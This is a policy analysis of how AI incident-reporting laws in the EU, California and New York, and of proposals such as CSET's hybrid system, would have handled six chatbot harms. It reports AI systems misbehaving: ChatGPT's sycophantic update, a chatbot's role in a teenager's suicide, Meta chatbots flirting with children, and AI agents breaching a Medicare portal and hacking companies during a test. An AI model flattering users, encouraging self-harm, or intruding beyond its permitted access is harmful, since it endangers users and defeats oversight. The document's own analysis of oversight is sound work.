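| Raine's death | Probably. Clause (a) includes deaths to which a system leads "indirectly" | No. Clause (b) requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and clause (c) a loss of control | Notice to a parent under Adam's Law, and an annual referral count | A referral total and OpenAI's protocols |
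| Grok's images | Probably, under clause (c) | No. The images are not among the three kinds of conduct that clause (b) covers | No report. SB 243 does not count images | Nothing new |
| Tumbler Ridge | Not in June 2025, because clause (a) requires actual harm. Arguable after the killings | No. Clause (b) does not cover a user planning a shooting | No report. SB 243 covers suicide, not violence against others | Nothing |

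Raine's death is the clearest match for the EU's definition, but a report would still have depended on OpenAI. The company denies that ChatGPT caused the death, and it might have decided on that basis that it had nothing to report. It also had to learn of the death first, and a chatbot company usually cannot tell when a user who stops writing has died. If OpenAI learned of the death only when the family sued, the AI Office would have received a report after the complaint was already public.

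The Tumbler Ridge case shows how much depends on a law's wording. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death, but only when a critical safety incident poses the risk. A user describing gun violence to a chatbot is not such an incident, so neither law would have covered the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025. The EU definition would not have helped in June either because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, it is based mainly on harm that has already occurred and leaves out near misses. After the killings, a lawyer could argue that the conversations had indirectly contributed to the deaths. However, the main complaint is about a decision by OpenAI's managers, which is not a malfunction of an AI system.

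Older privacy laws would have done more to bring the 2023 leak to light than any of the AI laws. The GDPR already required OpenAI to notify regulators. All 50 US states also have breach-notification laws, although the types of data they cover vary (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Some of those laws might not have applied, since the leak exposed only the last four digits of card numbers.

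Grok's images probably breached EU rules that protect privacy and other fundamental rights. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The ban should make it easier to classify a similar episode as a serious incident. The public had already seen Grok's images, so the useful part of a report would have been xAI's count of the pictures and the people in them, but the Act does not require the AI Office to pass that count on.

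Adam's Law might have prevented the GPT-4o and Meta failures without bringing them to light. It requires operators to assess the risks to children before releasing a substantially modified chatbot, and to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery" and simulated romance. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the April 2025 update, and this law would have given it a strong reason to.

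The law also requires independent audits. The first are due by 2029, and operators must post a high-level summary of each within 90 days of receiving it. An auditor who read Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children should have objected to them. Whether the public would have learned of the rules depends on how detailed the summary was, because the law keeps full reports confidential once the attorney general has them.

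### Notices to exposed users

In December 2025 a group of US state attorneys general asked AI companies to notify users who had been exposed to harmful outputs. The proposal resembles data breach notification. Unlike the laws above, it would inform the person affected instead of an official.

Notifying users would have worked well for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could not easily have identified every user who received an excessively flattering reply, but it knew who had used ChatGPT while the update was live. A short notice to all of them, giving the dates and describing the fault, would have let them reconsider advice they had received that week. It would also have informed the public, because millions of people would have received it.

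If it had applied to Meta, the proposal would have forced the company to look for children who had received romantic messages. Nobody outside Meta has been able to establish how many there were. The search would be complicated because software would miss some conversations and wrongly flag others, and Meta would need to know which users were children.

Notices to users are poorly suited to the two cases that involved deaths. A message to Adam Raine's account would have reached a suicidal teenager, not his parents. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the user was the danger, and the people who needed a warning were not in the conversation. A notice could also reinforce a delusion, since someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy may treat a correction from the company as further proof.

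### A federal bill on dangerous behaviour

No US federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require them to report it, including attempts to evade human oversight. The sponsor described the bill as a way to catch problems early and sound the alarm.

Two recent AI intrusions make a good case for requiring companies to disclose such incidents promptly. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test run, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

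The bill would probably have covered none of the six cases. ChatGPT did not evade OpenAI's oversight when it flattered users, and Meta's chatbots were following the company's rules when they flirted with children. Legislators would have to broaden the definition of dangerous behaviour to include a model that encourages suicide. The bill is best understood as addressing cases in which a company sees something alarming in a test and nobody has yet been harmed.

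### Combining several kinds of report

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a hybrid reporting system. Companies would have to report certain incidents. Other individuals and groups could report voluntarily under clear guidelines, and a third channel would take reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents and recommend changes, much as transport safety boards do.

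Only this proposal offers a plausible route for all six cases. OpenAI's testers could have reported their unease about GPT-4o, and Meta's child safety staff could have reported plans for romantic chatbots. An employee who disagreed with the Tumbler Ridge decision could have raised the objection elsewhere. The Raines could have submitted their son's conversations without first finding a lawyer. An investigator could then have asked for the company's records, a step that most of the cases lacked.

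Most of those routes depend on someone choosing to use them. CSET itself found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. Wei and Heim cite more encouraging evidence from a hospital emergency department, where staff reported most of the new incidents but patients, relatives and risk managers also helped identify some. A public channel would probably add cases that companies miss but not provide a reliable count.

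California and New York already let anyone report a critical safety incident to the state. However, under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), officials "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, and California's law makes the same distinction. A chatbot's advice on suicide, if a parent reported it, would also fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

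Adam's Law is more promising for complaints involving children. Operators must let third parties report child safety incidents to them directly, and the attorney general must open a complaints channel for consumers by 2028. But the law does not require operators to answer reports, or the attorney general to publish the complaints or their number. It therefore provides less than is suggested by the legislators' press release, California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, which describes an incident reporting mechanism that the attorney general oversees.

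### A common format, and reports to investors

The OECD has published a common framework for incident reports, intended as a benchmark for different countries and industries. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the framework uses the OECD's own definition of an incident, which covers more cases than the EU's because harm to health doesn't have to be serious. The Raine case and Grok's images would probably qualify, and the data leak might too.

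The framework does not require anyone to report. It would be useful if governments adopted it, because a company could then send much the same information everywhere and researchers could compare the results. For now, a death that might count as a serious incident in France would not be a critical safety incident in California. A common form cannot fix that difference unless the rules on which incidents must be reported also change.

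Securities law requires faster disclosure. Listed American companies must report a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, a public filing, within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Extending this rule to AI incidents would avoid the secrecy of the state laws.

The four-day disclosure rule would not have helped with these six cases. OpenAI was private during all four of its failures, and so was xAI when Grok made the images. Meta is listed, but its executives could have concluded that a document about chatbot replies was immaterial to a company of its size. The four days also start only when the company itself decides that an incident is material, so a company that decides otherwise faces no deadline.

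### Would regulators drown in reports?

Critics of mandatory reporting worry about the number of reports, with good reason. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the chatbot gave 1% of them one bad answer each week, and OpenAI had to report every case, officials would receive 624,000 reports a year about one type of failure at one company. Reading them at ten minutes each would take nearly 60 full-time staff.

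A regulator could require individual reports for deaths and serious injuries, one report for each faulty update or setting, and regular totals for everything else. OpenAI would then file one report on the GPT-4o update that made the chatbot overly flattering, regardless of how many users it affected. American vehicle rules already separate serious crashes from minor ones in a similar way.

The reporting triggers in the laws now in force are so narrow that officials in California and New York may receive almost no reports, and the RAISE Act does not require totals of less serious harm. To guard against missing reports, Wei and Heim suggest adding voluntary channels for events below a mandatory threshold. An official could then notice fifty similar complaints even if none of them met the threshold on its own.

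### Users' privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not want a government office to read. This is a strong reason not to send officials whole conversations by default, but a weaker reason not to report that a failure happened. SB 243 bans identifiers and personal information from its annual reports, and New York asks developers for only a "short and plain statement" of the incident.

Removing a name does not always protect someone's privacy. If a company reported that a teenager in a small town had died after talking to a chatbot, the neighbours would know who it was. Regulators could keep the details private and publish only the month, the type of failure and the model. Families could decide whether to say more.

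Notifying parents raises a harder problem, because a teenager who expects it may stop confiding in the chatbot and confide in no one. Adam's Law makes an exception when the notice would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it requires the operator to tell the child about the notice. Those protections are sensible, but the operator has to judge the risk at home using only what the child has told the chatbot.

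A broad reporting duty can also serve purposes other than safety. According to Wei and Heim, China has required generative AI services to report "illegal content" to the government since 2023. Illegal content there includes a good deal of political speech. A duty to report a list of specific harms is therefore safer than a duty to report anything unlawful.

### Self-incrimination

American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals. In practice, companies worry that plaintiffs will use a prompt and honest report against them, as the Raines' lawyers did with OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update.

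One solution is to send reports to a body that cannot impose penalties, as American aviation does. Wei and Heim point out that this also helps because regulators may not want reports if a large number would make them look ineffective.

Full immunity would go too far, since a family could lose its claim over a death because the company had filed a report. A more modest rule would stop plaintiffs from treating the report itself as an admission but still let them obtain the conversations and internal messages in discovery. New York's law moves slightly in this direction. It creates no right for individuals to sue over violations, and a separate section lets large developers argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

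Penalties for not reporting also have to be large enough to deter companies. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). These developers have annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the first penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company facing dozens of lawsuits could easily decide to stay quiet and risk the penalty.

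### Small companies

When California debated Adam's Law, the American Innovators Network objected to disproportionate costs for start-ups, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the obligations burdensome and overly prescriptive, according to a California State Assembly analysis. TechNet, another trade group, was concerned about overlap with SB 243. Legislators responded by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the audits until 2032.

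That exemption is reasonable for audits, which require outside specialists, but revenue is a poor guide to risk. A companion chatbot can attract many teenagers long before its operator earns $500 million a year. The number of children who use a service would be a better test.

Reporting a death costs much less than an audit. A small company that learns a user has died could complete a short form in an afternoon, and would need to gather most of the same facts for its own lawyers anyway. The revenue exemption in Adam's Law reflects this, since it does not cover the duties to notify parents and preserve conversations. The frontier laws spare most small companies because few can afford to train a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations. As a result, these laws do not cover small companion chatbots at all.

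### Reports that the public never sees

California and New York both exempt critical safety incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist who knew a company had filed one could not use those laws to obtain it. Officials must keep the annual summaries anonymous and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If only one company reports one incident in a year, officials following those rules could disclose almost nothing about it in the summary.

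Supporters of confidentiality can point out that a regulator may act on a report without publishing it, and that companies will be more candid if competitors and plaintiffs cannot read the full report. Some details should stay secret for a time. For instance, an account of how someone stole a model's weights could help others commit similar thefts.

Those reasons apply much less to a consumer chatbot. Telling people that an update made ChatGPT flatter them, or that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, does little to help attackers and lets users protect themselves. Mandatory reporting also doesn't stop a company from publishing its own account. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but the public learned the details because the company also released a technical report and allowed an outside organisation to investigate.

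Adam's Law keeps the full audit report confidential but requires the company to publish a summary within 90 days. This compromise is workable, but it covers only audits. The same rule for incidents could require the summary to give the date, the model, the type of harm, the number of people affected and when the company first knew. A company that needed longer to fix a security hole could ask the regulator for an extension.
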